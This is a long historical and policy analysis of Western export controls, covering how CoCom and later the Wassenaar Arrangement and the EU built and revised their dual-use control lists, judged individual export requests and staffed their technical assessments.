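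The size of the cut depends on what one counts. The press report that Raanan cites, published ten months before the members settled the list, forecast that the number of controlled products would fall from at least 130,000 to between 8,000 and 10,000, a reduction of over 90 per cent. Removal from the list did not always free an item from control, because the members agreed that individual countries would go on controlling dropped goods that could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or to missiles. After the June 1990 meeting, the United States had removed only 22 of the 30 dropped entries from its own list. It kept about three because of missiles and five because of nuclear weapons.

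Writing a list from scratch also prevents a single government from keeping an item controlled by objecting to its removal. Every government must agree before an item goes on the new list, so a government that wants the control has to persuade the others. The National Academies recommended rebuilding the list occasionally, partly for this reason, hoping to clear out less advanced products that had accumulated over the years. But they described the way CoCom was constructing the core list as "methodologically ad hoc" and proposed a more systematic method.

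### Ranking items and letting them expire

The method was meant for the American government, which had no good way to compare a control's security value with the harm it caused. Defence officials did not have to rank the items they proposed, and trade and foreign policy officials did not have to say which controls did the most harm. Nobody had clear authority to decide between them, and the departments often deadlocked.

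Once officials had divided the candidate items into narrow "item-groups", military and intelligence authorities would rank the groups by the security risk of selling them to the Soviet Union, taking into account how easily each could be controlled. They would then distribute a fixed number of points, such as 1,000, in proportion to how strongly they wanted each control. Because the total was fixed, giving more points to supercomputers would leave fewer for other items.

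The National Academies doubted that economic and diplomatic costs could be ranked as exactly. The defence establishment is a hierarchy and can settle on one order of priorities, whereas trade and foreign policy interests belong to many different groups. The Academies suggested that an independent advisory group, appointed by the secretaries of state and commerce, sort the same item-groups into three broad categories, according to whether trade in them was of great importance, importance or limited importance to American aims. A designated decision-maker would then compare benefits and costs under guidelines from the president.

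The following example is invented, including the item-groups, the points and the rule for combining them. An item-group loses 200 points if trade in it is of great importance, 100 if it is of importance and none if it is of limited importance.

| Item-group (invented example) | Security points | Importance of trade | Deduction | Net points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | 380 | Limited | 0 | 380 | Control |
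| Precision milling machines | 290 | Important | 100 | 190 | Control |
| Modern telephone exchanges | 170 | Great | 200 | −30 | Free |
| Array processors for sonar | 120 | Limited | 0 | 120 | Control |
| Personal computers | 40 | Great | 200 | −160 | Free |

In this example, telephone exchanges come off the control list and array processors stay on it, even though the military worries more about the exchanges. Better telephones would help Soviet reformers and Western manufacturers, while few civilians would miss the array processors. Personal computers score low on security because no government could keep them out of the Soviet Union.

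Changing the deductions can change the result. If the decision-maker deducted 150 points instead of 200 for trade of great importance, the telephone exchanges would score plus 20 and stay on the list. No technical study can show which figure is right, because the choice depends on how much security a government will give up for trade and diplomacy. The method at least lets senior officials see that they are making this choice.

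The method also has weaknesses. A fixed number of points forces officials to rank items but does not limit how many they propose, since they can give one point each to hundreds of minor products. Only the costs can limit the length of the list. The result also depends on how items are grouped. Officials who split milling machines into five types might give each type too few points to survive the deduction, even though they wanted to control all five.

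CoCom's members could in principle have gone through the same steps together, but the National Academies thought it unlikely that many would adopt "so systematic and labor intensive an approach". This doubt is plausible, because the Academies' earlier study had found that most members put little effort into assessing items. The Academies wanted the cost categories published but expected the American points to be secret, so the allies would presumably have received the resulting list without the ranking behind it. The Academies hoped that the allies would still benefit from better-argued American proposals, and that a shorter list would let CoCom review all of it every year.

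The National Academies suggested automatic expiry after eight years for items that had not otherwise been removed. They reasoned that the West had, on average, been unable to keep a technological lead over the Soviet Union for longer than that. A manufacturer could report to a public database any shipment of a product that exceeded the previous best on a property used in a control. Member governments would certify the reports, and others could challenge them through CoCom. Products with that level of performance would leave the list eight years after the first commercial shipment. For example, if a company first sold a milling machine accurate to 5 microns in March 1984, machines of that accuracy would leave the list in March 1992.

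Members could keep a special technology on the list for up to eight more years, but only if they agreed unanimously before the end of the seventh year. Manufacturers would have had a good reason to report quickly, since reporting early would have let them sell sooner. The weakness is relying on an average catch-up time, because the Soviet Union might take three years to catch up on one product and fifteen on another, and the date of the first Western sale does not show which. Controls on a technology with a fifteen-year lead would have depended on every member agreeing to renew them.

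For supercomputers, the Academies suggested indexing as another option, which means raising the control threshold as the performance of the whole group rises. Either approach would have made items more likely to come off the list as time passed. CoCom dissolved before it could gain much experience with a shorter list.

### Wassenaar's annual review

The founders of the Wassenaar Arrangement started from existing controls. The CoCom lists stayed in national use while one of the founders' working groups drafted new lists, which the founders put into effect from 1 November 1996, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015).

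To change the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists, a government proposes an addition, a deletion or a different threshold, and technical specialists in the Experts Group discuss the proposal. Decisions are made by the Plenary, an assembly of all 42 members that normally meets each December and acts on recommendations from the Experts Group and other subsidiary bodies. The change enters the list if no member objects.

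Each state then puts the new list into its own law at its own pace. The European Union takes almost a year. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records that the list the EU published in November 2025 incorporated the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024. CoCom's 60 days were short by comparison, although its members also had to change their national rules.

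The Wassenaar Arrangement continued to revise its control lists after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Because of the pandemic, that December's Plenary was the first since 2019. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reports new controls on supersonic flight technology and on rim-driven motors for submarines, and updated controls on high-performance computers and some lasers. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) reports in general terms that members "updated and improved" the lists. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders used in advanced 3D printing.

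In December 2025 the chair announced revised and deleted entries but no newly adopted controls. The National Law Review describes many of the export-control bodies' latest changes as loosening limits for industry. The general power limit for one class of industrial laser rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts. Rechargeable battery cells now need a licence only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350. The December 2025 lists were still current in late November 2026, with the next Plenary due in December.

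Russia has therefore not blocked all additions since 2022. The European Commission said only that Russia's behaviour had limited the number of changes in 2024. Quantum computers and the most advanced chips, which several members wanted to control, do not appear in the chairs' announcements. This is consistent with the reports of Russian blocking but does not prove them, since a government with its own chipmakers might also have opposed the controls and let Russia object.

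Because Wassenaar requires unanimity, a member that is a likely target of new controls can keep new technologies off the list. Removals are easier to agree on, since they help exporters everywhere. The National Academies worried about a different problem under CoCom, where the strictest member could use the unanimity rule to keep old products under control.

### Common controls outside Wassenaar

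Governments that could not get an item onto the Wassenaar list have always been free to control it themselves. EU law allows a member state to adopt a national list, and other member states may then require licences for the same items. In July 2026 the European Commission published the latest compilation, with lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). National lists can leave gaps because other countries may follow them but do not have to. If the Netherlands controls a machine and a neighbour does not, a buyer can order from the neighbour.

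In January 2024 the Commission proposed a common solution, but it faced a legal difficulty. The Commission can update the EU list itself unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, objects. However, updates must reflect commitments that the member states have accepted as members of the international control bodies or through treaties, and a control that Russia had blocked in Wassenaar did not seem to qualify.

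The member states got round this by making the commitments without waiting for Wassenaar to adopt them. On 23 May 2025 they informed the Commission that they had all agreed, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) argues that such commitments count even if Wassenaar has not yet added the items to its list. This is a generous reading of the law, since Wassenaar works by consensus and its members had not reached consensus on the items, but neither the Parliament nor the Council stopped the update.

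The EU's new control list appeared on 14 November 2025, less than six months after the member states gave notice. It put the additional items, including quantum computers and very powerful chips, in a separate "500 series" of EU-only entries. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) describes these entries as responses to risks on which the control bodies could not agree unanimously but EU states could.

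The member states accepted more commitments on 15 April 2026, and the resulting update took effect on 20 November. Most of the additions concern chips for data centres and equipment for making chips. Others cover machines that make silicon carbide fibres, 3D printers for explosives and propellants, and technology for developing gas turbine compressors. The Commission also narrowed one of the previous year's controls, whereas CoCom's members rarely corrected a new entry so quickly. Quantum computers remain on the list, but a general entry no longer covers the technology for developing or making them.

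The common controls extend beyond the EU. Norway takes part in the same control bodies and copies the EU list into its own regulations, so it should adopt the new entries too, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026). Mondaq's *European Commission Revises Dual Use List* notes that the United States introduced many of the 2025 controls before the EU did. These governments have thus arrived at similar lists by coordinating or by following each other's example, without a new organisation or a joint vote.

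This route still depends on agreement, but among a smaller group of governments with more similar views. All 27 EU states had to accept the commitments, so one reluctant government could presumably have held them up. However, Wassenaar members outside the group do not have to control the additional items, and companies there can sell them unless national law forbids it. The Commission's memorandum also does not explain how the member states judged the military value of each item, so outsiders cannot tell whether they applied Wassenaar's criteria or simply matched American controls.

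The EU's sanctions against Russia also cover the additional entries. According to the National Law Review, the sanctions forbid the sale to Russia of anything on the EU's dual-use list, with limited exceptions. Once the EU states have agreed on an entry of their own, the ban therefore applies to it even if Russia vetoed the same entry in Wassenaar.

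## How single export requests are judged

Suppose a West German company in the 1970s applied to its government for a licence to sell an embargoed milling machine to a Polish factory. Officials in Bonn could refuse the licence without telling any other government, but to approve it they had to ask CoCom for a one-off exception.

### From the exporter to Paris and back

CoCom's national delegates met once a week in Paris to consider exception requests. Officials in each capital reviewed a request and recommended approving all of it, approving part of it or refusing it. A delegate who had no answer yet could "reserve" his government's opinion until a later meeting. If every government eventually agreed, CoCom advised West Germany that it could license the machine.

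The review in Washington was particularly elaborate. The State Department consulted the Defense, Commerce, Energy and Treasury departments, with the CIA as adviser. Disagreements went first to deputy assistant secretaries and then to assistant secretaries. *Export Controls* (1979), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, says that the State Department did not give CoCom an answer without the agreement of the Defense Department and the other agencies concerned. Because CoCom's own decisions had to be unanimous, a single American department could hold up a German sale that everyone else had accepted.

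Most other delegates could decide requests themselves. The State Department wanted its own delegate to be able to decide routine cases, and it asked the delegation to start recommending answers. In 25 of 27 test cases, the recommendation matched what the departments later decided. The long review in Washington apparently seldom changed the answer, although the two exceptions may have been the important cases.

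### What reviewers weighed

American reviewers applied the same criteria to exception requests as to licence applications from American companies. They looked at the item's technical specification, its intended use, the buyer, and whether the buyer could get something similar outside CoCom. GAO's *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983) shows how officials applied these criteria in eight cases. Critics had attacked all eight decisions, so the cases are not typical, but they show what made such decisions difficult.

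Technical review went badly wrong in 1970, when the United States licensed five systems for finding oil to the Soviet Union. Officials analysed the equipment's software and compared its speed and capacity with control thresholds that had not been written with array processors in mind. They did not notice that the array processors inside could also help to detect submarines, although this had been widely reported when the first commercial model appeared in 1968. GAO could not tell whether the reviewers had been careless or did not understand the technology.

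Intended use was the main issue in 1975, when an American company applied to sell a large computer to the Kama River truck plant, because a computer with spare capacity could also be used for weapons research. Officials could not work out how much capacity the plant's foundry needed without relying on Soviet data, so they concentrated on safeguards. They wanted the company's staff to stay on site for four or five years and report how the plant used its computer time. The company refused to let its employees collect this information for the US government, because the Soviet authorities might accuse them of spying. Instead, a representative of the truck plant sent monthly reports to the American embassy, and the company countersigned them. GAO could not establish whether the licence contained all the agreed safeguards, because the Commerce Department had lost the document.

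Written promises about end use were even weaker. European businessmen told the Office of Technology Assessment that diversions from civilian to military use were hard to detect, and that little could be done about a communist buyer who broke a promise. An American official said that receiving the signed letters "makes us feel good" but admitted that they might have limited effect.

Officials sometimes checked foreign availability in person. In 1972 the Commerce Department sent a technician to a Swiss factory, where he watched American and Swiss machines grind precision ball bearings side by side and concluded they were comparable. The United States then licensed the American machines, although everyone involved knew they would probably ease a Soviet military shortage of such bearings. Four months earlier, an interagency committee had unanimously recommended refusal, despite evidence of foreign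 suppliers. President Nixon had visited Moscow in the meantime, so the technician's finding may have been more a justification for the decision than its cause. Nobody seems to have asked whether the Swiss might agree to stop selling.

### Delays

CoCom's rules called for a decision 18 days after a government submitted a request. If there was no decision by then, the delegates returned to the request two weeks later, and the submitting government could then allow further extensions of a week at a time. In the first half of 1977, the United States decided 41 of 202 requests by the first deadline and another 31 within the two-week extension. It missed both deadlines for the remaining 130. Some American export-control officials did not know the deadlines existed.

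GAO examined 76 requests that CoCom resolved in the second half of 1977. The sample included all the refusals and withdrawals but only a fifth of the approved requests submitted that year, so difficult cases were heavily overrepresented. Of the 76 requests, 48 needed no separate American licence. The United States reserved its opinion on at least 25 of these, and other members did so on five. The American delay averaged nine days for approved requests from 1977 and 85 days for the harder group of refusals, withdrawals and requests left over from 1976. The slowest other member averaged about two days for that harder group.

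The remaining 28 requests included American equipment or technology, which also needed a re-export licence from the United States. These requests took 189 days on average, compared with 57 for the others. The gap exaggerates the effect of the licences, because the group with American content also had a larger share of difficult cases. Among approved requests from 1977, the average was 37 days with American content and 29 without. Still, the delays led companies to look for substitutes for American components, and at least three governments told their exporters to get the American licence before applying at home.

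The allies caused some of the delay. In five cases that the United States held for more than 90 days, American officials said the original request lacked necessary data, and the submitting governments took 85 to 266 days to supply it. Some of these officials also suspected other members of leaving the detailed checking to the United States and then letting it take the blame.

### What the refusal figures show

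*Multilateral Export Control Policy* gives the results for four years:

| Year | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Total | Refused, as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 1,380 | 0.9% |
| 1975 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 1,798 | 1.2% |
| 1976 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 1,057 | 3.4% |
| 1977 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 1,087 | 2.9% |

The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977. Other members may have objected to some of the same sales, or kept quiet because they expected the Americans to object. The United States also submitted roughly 40 per cent of the requests in these years, and CoCom refused none of them. American companies led the world in computers and were often the only suppliers. Computers rose from 23 per cent of the value of approved exceptions in 1971 to 63 per cent in 1977.

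A low refusal rate is compatible with a lax system, but also with a strict one in which exporters know the rules and do not submit hopeless cases. The refusal rate in American national licensing was even lower. The government issued 50,737 licences in 1977 and denied 348 applications, according to GAO's *Administration of U.S. Export Licensing Should Be Consolidated To Be More Responsive* (1978). A later GAO report, *Export Control Regulation Could Be Reduced Without Affecting National Security*, found that officials carefully examined fewer than one application in 17. Most of those applications were for low-technology goods or friendly countries, so the finding does not show that reviewers approved requests for embargoed goods without careful examination.

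Counts of refusals can leave out requests that were withdrawn after a member objected. In 1978 the United States asked CoCom to approve the sale of a laser with welding equipment to the Soviet car maker Zil. Another member objected, partly because the Americans had recently blocked its own request to sell Zil the same type of equipment. The United States withdrew the request, so it did not count as a refusal. The American company later got licences for lasers without the welding equipment. Welding accessories needed no export licence, so GAO thought it conceivable that Zil had obtained both.

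The number of requests also doesn't show that the largest sales often failed. In 1976 members approved requests worth $162 million and refused requests worth $24 million, while governments withdrew requests worth $187 million. The average withdrawn request was worth more than $5 million, and the average approved one less than $200,000. One or two very large deals may explain most of the value withdrawn in 1976, because withdrawals came to only $9 million in 1977.

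The figures also leave out sales that governments stopped at home, sales that companies never proposed, and difficult cases that governments withheld from CoCom. They show that members rarely vetoed a sale once another government had put it forward, but not how many sales the controls prevented.

### The TASS computer

In 1978 the American company Sperry Univac was waiting for a licence to sell TASS, the official Soviet news agency, a computer system for switching messages between news offices. According to a press report from before the decision, *Sperry Univac Computers Might Carry News of Moscow Olympics*, the system would have carried stories by TASS and foreign news agencies during the 1980 Olympic Games. The Soviet side had reportedly indicated that it would blame the White House for poor coverage if the Americans blocked the network.

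President Carter cancelled the $6.8 million sale in July 1978. Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* called this his administration's first major response to the sentencing of Soviet dissidents. JTA's *Carter Takes Economic Action Against the Soviet Union* reported that he told about twenty members of Congress of the decision at the White House, including Senator Henry Jackson, who had called for an embargo on the computer. Carter reversed the decision in April 1979, but the contract eventually went to a French company.

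These accounts give only a political reason for the refusal. The United States had different grounds for refusing to let another computer, the Cyber 76, go to Moscow. Time reported that Defense Department scientists were alarmed because an earlier model did secret work for the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, such as deciphering codes and analysing tracking reports on Soviet submarines. An exporter can try to meet that kind of objection by offering a less powerful machine or better safeguards, but Sperry Univac could do nothing about the dissidents.

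The case made the American system look unpredictable. The refusal and its reversal bewildered West German officials, most of whom seemed to think that human rights in the Soviet Union should not determine decisions on re-export licences. French officials criticised the original refusal even though a French company had profited from it. Other Europeans suspected that the United States had held up the licence until foreign competitors lost interest and then granted it to help its own company. But a foreign competitor won the contract, which is hard to reconcile with this suspicion.

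### Suspicions of commercial motive

Even before the TASS affair, governments had suspected one another of using CoCom for commercial ends. In 1973 the West German company Kraftwerk Union settled the economic terms for a $600 million nuclear power plant in Kaliningrad. The United States and Britain objected in CoCom in January 1975 because the Soviet Union had never agreed to international inspections of its nuclear facilities. West Germany announced in March 1976 that the project was dead, officially because of a disagreement about supplying electricity to West Berlin. Many suspected that the United States had wanted to protect Westinghouse, an American competitor reportedly interested in the contract. But the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that blocking the German reactor in CoCom would also reduce Westinghouse's chance of selling one to the Soviet Union.

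French officials described a tactic in which a country that had not yet developed a product would object when another member tried to sell it, then change its mind once it had its own version. Competitors also learned from exception requests which customers were buying what. This was a particular worry when governments asked industry advisers to help with reviews.

The large number of American requests added to these suspicions. Foreigners often saw it as an attempt to reach communist markets first, while Americans thought it showed that their companies obeyed the rules more strictly. The National Academies looked for evidence that the United States had used the exceptions process for unfair commercial advantage, especially on visits to Europe and Asia, and found none. This is some evidence against the suspicions, because officials there had good reason to mention a convincing example. But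 the investigators were American and CoCom's records were secret, so the finding does not rule out individual abuses.

CoCom had no readily searchable file of past decisions, so a government could not easily check whether members had approved a similar machine for a similar buyer a year earlier. The Academies suggested creating one. They also suggested that members release some information about approved and refused cases after about six months, when it would no longer be useful to competitors.

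### The grades of control in the 1980s

By the mid-1980s, CoCom had several procedures for items of differing sophistication. The National Academies list five:

| Procedure | What the exporting government had to do |
|---|---|
| General embargo | Obtain unanimous approval for an exception |
| Favourable consideration | Submit the case to CoCom, which looked on it favourably if it met conditions set out in the list |
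| One-time review, or "45-day" procedure | Submit a type of product for a decision within 45 days; later sales of a listed model needed little or no review |
| Notification | Tell CoCom 30 days before shipment, without needing its approval |
| Administrative exception | Decide alone and report monthly statistics, usually afterwards |

One list category could cover several of these grades. A powerful computer might fall under the general embargo, while a government could approve the export of a slower one at its own discretion. Governments therefore argued about which grade applied to a product as well as whether to approve the sale. They could also ask the exporter to substitute a less capable model.

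Supervision of administrative exceptions, the lowest grade, was weak in the 1970s. These exceptions accounted for about $100 million of exports a year, half as much as exception requests. GAO found that the monthly reports were 18 months late on average, and that the United States gave them only a cursory look.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop making exceptions to the general embargo for the Soviet Union, though they could still make them for Eastern Europe. Decisions on Soviet orders became simpler, since even a plainly civilian use no longer justified an exception. But the policy also created an obvious loophole, because technology sold to Eastern Europe might end up in the Soviet Union, as West German officials had already warned.

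American officials also reconsidered existing licences. In 1978 they had allowed a company to give the Soviet Union technical data on advanced metal coatings. The Defense Department had at first opposed the sale because the coatings could improve military jet engines, but later agreed to a compromise. In January 1980 the government suspended the licences and then revoked them, using what GAO called essentially the same information as before. By then the company had handed over all the data. Officials had become less willing to accept the risk, although the coatings were no more dangerous than in 1978.

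CoCom treated China more and more generously during the same decade. At the end of 1985 members moved certain equipment in 27 list categories to national discretion for Chinese buyers, so governments could approve these sales without consulting the others first. They also agreed to process exception requests for China faster. In 1979 French officials had thought that favouring one communist country would make a mockery of the committee's purpose. West German officials had feared it might destroy CoCom, but the committee lasted more than eight years after the 1985 change.

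Policy towards the Soviet Union had also softened by August 1990, when the United States licensed six mainframe computers worth $32 million for safety studies of Soviet nuclear reactors. Their maker, Control Data, said they were the most powerful computers the West had ever sent to the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990). The company had waited nine months for the licence.

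### Reporting refusals under the Wassenaar Arrangement

Wassenaar's members decide on exports alone, including sales of AI chips to China, so they have no exception requests. They do report certain decisions to each other afterwards. The Wassenaar Arrangement has these rules for dual-use items:

| Decision | When members report it | Main contents of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of an item on the basic list | Twice a year, as totals | Item, quantity, destination country, number of refusals and reason |
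| Refusal of a Sensitive or Very Sensitive item | Individually, within 60 days and preferably within 30 | Item, quantity, names of the buyer and any intermediaries, stated use and reason |
| Licence or transfer of a Sensitive or Very Sensitive item | Twice a year, as totals | Item, quantity and destination country |

If Germany refuses to sell a sensitive machine to a suspicious trading company, the other members should soon learn the company's name and can watch for it in the applications they receive. Sharing refusals partly meets the need the National Academies saw in CoCom for a file of past decisions. Members learn much less about approvals. If Italy licenses a similar machine, its half-yearly report does not have to name the buyer or the intended use, and Italy does not have to report approvals at all for items on the basic list. Other members can ask for more detail through diplomatic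 channels.

Governments also have some freedom to decide what to report, because the rules apply only to refusals and transfers "relevant to the purposes of the Arrangement". The rules also cover only exports to countries outside the arrangement. Russia is a member, so a government that refuses to sell a machine tool to a Russian factory has no duty under these rules to warn the other members.

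## Who makes the judgement: specialist staff or existing experts

CoCom's written criteria left much to the judgement of the people who applied them. In 1987 the National Academies complained that the system lacked well-defined criteria. Even a detailed list entry does not settle every case. *Revising export control lists* (2018) points out that companies, regulators, other governments and academics interpret the same list differently. Deciding whether a milling machine's accuracy matters to a Soviet submarine yard requires knowledge of machine tools, submarines and the yard's existing equipment. CoCom's members had to find people with that knowledge or make the judgement without it.

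### CoCom's delegates and secretariat

The founders planned for ministers or their representatives to set policy in a Consultative Group and for a committee of officials to carry it out. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the Consultative Group soon stopped operating. The committee then handled both tasks, and its delegates in 1979 were mid-level "diplomatic and technical specialists".

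The Wall Street Journal article *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* (Kempe and Lachica, 1984) gives a less favourable account of the delegates. Relying partly on unnamed CoCom sources, it reported that delegates were rarely technological experts and often had neither trade nor military expertise. The Japanese delegate, for example, had previously been a cultural attaché in Manila. One delegate's career is weak evidence, and the two accounts may both be accurate if diplomats led the delegations and brought specialists to particular negotiations.

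A delegate who only passed on his capital's answer to an exception request did not need to understand the product. List reviews required more technical knowledge, because members rewrote proposals during the meetings. The British government papers in Armstrong's *Chancellor's Papers on COCOM and Other Defence Matters* (1983) mention American proposals on aircraft engines and vanadium that changed "at the table". The papers also show that British officials worried that the broad wording of a proposal on printed circuit boards would accidentally embargo simple control systems that ran on punched paper tape, and that they had to ask the Americans what "memory" meant.

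The secretariat in Paris could not make up for what delegates lacked. Kempe and Lachica put CoCom's annual budget at half a million dollars. The Pentagon had given the organisation its first photocopier in 1983, and its offices in an annex of the US embassy had no air conditioner. An online encyclopedia article, *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*, gives a staff of 14 for the 1980s, which is uncertain but consistent with the other descriptions. A staff that small could maintain the lists and run meetings, but could hardly have checked an American claim about Soviet sonar.

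At a high-level meeting in April 1983, CoCom members discussed the shortage of staff, space and equipment. *COCOM*, a paper by a US Army major (Lewis, 1990), reports that an American panel on technology transfer, set up in 1984, found the facilities and administration in Paris wholly inadequate. The United States then took the lead in modernising them. This improved the secretariat's support for meetings, but governments still assessed the goods themselves. In January 1988, the staff was still small and worked in the embassy annex, according to *U.S. Seeks Support for Strengthening Of Export Controls at Cocom Meeting* (Browning, 1988).

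### Where governments found their experts

The American government had more technical advice than it could easily coordinate. *A Proposal for Increased Use of Industry Technical Expertise* (Freedenberg, 1991) describes three sets of groups that worked on control lists. Freedenberg, a former Senate aide and Commerce Department under secretary for export administration, wanted that department's committees to have more influence.

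| Groups | Who ran them | Members | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Technical Task Groups | State Department | Government staff, with industry advisers if the chairperson wanted them | American positions for CoCom negotiations |
| 12 Technical Working Groups | Institute for Defense Analyses, under a Defense Department contract | Volunteers with Secret clearance, about half from government and half from industry and universities | The Militarily Critical Technologies List and draft proposals for CoCom |
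| 10 Technical Advisory Committees | Commerce Department | About 90 per cent from industry | Advice on thresholds, foreign availability and licensing |

Intelligence agencies added their own analysts. According to a memorandum in the CIA's archive, a Technology Transfer Intelligence Committee was meant to coordinate the agencies' support for export-control officials, and the Defense Intelligence Agency was examining the military implications of technology transfers. *Corporatists vs. Conservative* (1984), an article in the advocacy magazine *Multinational Monitor*, mentions further task forces and panels, as well as a "Tiger Team" of unpaid naval reserve officers who monitored trade with the Soviet bloc.

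This advice did not settle whose judgement counted. By 1987 the Pentagon could veto foreign sales of computer chips and other advanced products. Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, was publicly trying to take back control of export policy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cut High-Tech Export Curbs, Baldrige Urges* (1987).

Technical work gave the United States influence in Paris. Many observers cited in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) thought carefully documented cases had done more to make the allies cooperative than the firm signals about Soviet trade that the Reagan administration credited. The allies listened when American officials could show that the Soviet military had used a specific Western technology to make or deploy weapons, but they did not necessarily accept the broader American idea of what was militarily relevant.

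A government without its own experts could not test the case for a proposed control. British officials recognised this in February 1983. Britain had mostly been passive, and they advised ministers that it should examine American proposals on their merits, using its own analysis of risks, costs and benefits, and support the Americans vigorously where they had a good case. They argued that better intelligence and analysis were essential for "a capacity for independent judgement".

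The same papers give an example of how this capacity was useful. The United States wanted to control certain pressure pipes and tubes used in submarines. British intelligence advised that Soviet factories were already better at making them than the Americans believed. If the British were right, the pipes failed CoCom's deficiency criterion, and a government that relied on American evidence would have had no reason to object to the control. In July 1983 the British defence ministry was seeking approval for a small technology transfer unit in its Defence Intelligence Staff to study which technologies the Soviet Union most wanted and advise the British delegates to CoCom.

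Smaller countries often had nobody to staff a specialist unit. The National Academies report that these countries' governments removed confidential details from exception requests and then asked industry advisers to evaluate them. The workload was also heavy. Kempe and Lachica report that the negotiations before July 1984 dealt mainly with a list of 100 American requests, on subjects from robots to diesel engines.

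Large countries also used company experts, which the Academies' contrast between large and small members understates. Freedenberg reports that by 1991 the electronics company Philips had supplied a technical representative to the Dutch delegation for more than a decade. Siemens supplied experts to the West German delegation, and the computer maker ICL supplied them to the British one.

Using engineers from industry as experts created a conflict of interest. Suppose a French company wants to sell a telephone exchange to Hungary, and an engineer from a rival firm helps another government evaluate the request. The engineer may recognise the product even without the company's name, and learn which customer is ready to buy. He could also exaggerate the exchange's military value to stop the sale. When members discuss the control list, he is tempted instead to describe his own firm's products as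 harmless or widely available.

Freedenberg found that other companies in the Netherlands, West Germany and Britain had not complained, but that American companies often suspected Philips, Siemens and ICL of profiting from inside information. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of fairness, since a competitor would rarely have known what a delegation's adviser had seen. The American suspicions are no stronger as evidence of unfairness, because Freedenberg gives no case in which a company misused what it learned.

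Sometimes the best source of technical knowledge was a company with a stake in the decision. In 1983 British officials were prepared to accept permanent controls on aircraft engines for military use only if Rolls-Royce engines already promised to Romania were exempt. Rolls-Royce accepted the arrangement. Few people outside the company could have judged the technical wording as well, but the company also had more to lose from it than most.

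### The proposal for a military subcommittee

According to the National Academies, supporters of a larger role for defence ministries argued that it would remedy governments' reliance on companies for technical advice, both in national export controls and in CoCom itself. The Reagan administration asked CoCom to establish a military subcommittee, which would have given defence officials a permanent place in its work.

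The allies could reasonably have feared that a permanent military body would bring the Pentagon's approach into every CoCom discussion. At the ministerial meeting of January 1982, the United States had tried to widen the strategic criteria to cover equipment less directly relevant to the military balance, and the other members had overwhelmingly rejected the change. European officials also complained that the Pentagon was dictating American positions in CoCom, although the State Department was legally in charge. Many saw Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, as the central figure.

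By July 1984, the United States had at least delayed its request, according to Kempe and Lachica. It had also given up trying to turn CoCom into a treaty organisation. West European delegates had warned that their parliaments would not approve one. Their warning applied most directly to a treaty, but a permanent subcommittee would also have made CoCom look more like a formal institution.

CoCom's members had reached a compromise by October 1985, when the International Herald Tribune reported that the West would assess exports with military uses. On 15 November the British member of parliament Paddy Ashdown asked about the composition of CoCom's "new military committee". The Foreign Office minister Malcolm Rifkind replied that the members had agreed to establish "not a military committee, but a group of security and technology experts" (Hansard, 1985). The group would make technical assessments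 of the transfer of technology to the Soviet bloc and China, and the British government expected all CoCom members to take part.

The National Academies describe the same body as a group of military experts, most of whom represented defence ministries. Rifkind's description was more diplomatic, but he was pointing to a real difference from the American proposal, which was that the experts met independently of CoCom and reported their findings to the member governments. The United States had gained a regular forum for defence experts, but they had no formal place in CoCom's decisions.

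The distinction matters when governments disagree. If the experts had found that a Western array processor would improve Soviet sonar, a subcommittee would have presented this finding to CoCom's delegates, and a government that still wanted to sell the processor would have had to argue against CoCom's own assessment. Under the compromise, each government received the finding at home. Its trade and foreign ministries could weigh it against other interests before instructing their delegate, or disregard it without having to explain themselves in Paris.

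There is little evidence of how much the group achieved. The National Academies include it among CoCom's improvements, and Lewis thought advisers with military expertise could review dual-use technology more effectively. But in describing the group, neither cites an item that members listed or freed on its advice. The large cuts of 1990 and 1991 followed a political reassessment of the Soviet threat, so they do not show whether the experts had much influence.

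### Comparing four staffing models

CoCom's experience suggests four ways to staff the assessment of strategic significance. The ratings below are rough judgements based on that experience.

| Model | Independence from companies | Access to secret intelligence | Cost to the organisation | Continuity between reviews | Acceptability to members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent technical staff at the centre | High | Low | Moderate | High | Uncertain |
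| Standing group of defence experts | High | High | Low | Fairly high | Moderate, if it only advises |
| Experts sent from capitals as needed | Varies by country | High for large countries | Low | Low | High |
| Industry advisory committees | Low | Usually low | Very low | Moderate | High at home, lower in a joint body |

A permanent central staff was attractive mainly because it would let small countries take part in technical assessments without asking their companies. The National Academies mention a proposal to strengthen CoCom's technical staff for this purpose. Permanent staff would also have remembered why members had chosen a particular limit, and could have kept the file of past decisions that CoCom lacked.

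Cost was not a serious obstacle to hiring specialist staff. In 1983 British officials estimated the basic staff costs of about thirty extra people for enforcing export controls at £300,000 a year, or about £10,000 each. Ten engineers at twice that rate would have cost £200,000 a year, a large addition to CoCom's budget but a small sum compared with the $214 million in exceptions that members approved in 1977 alone.

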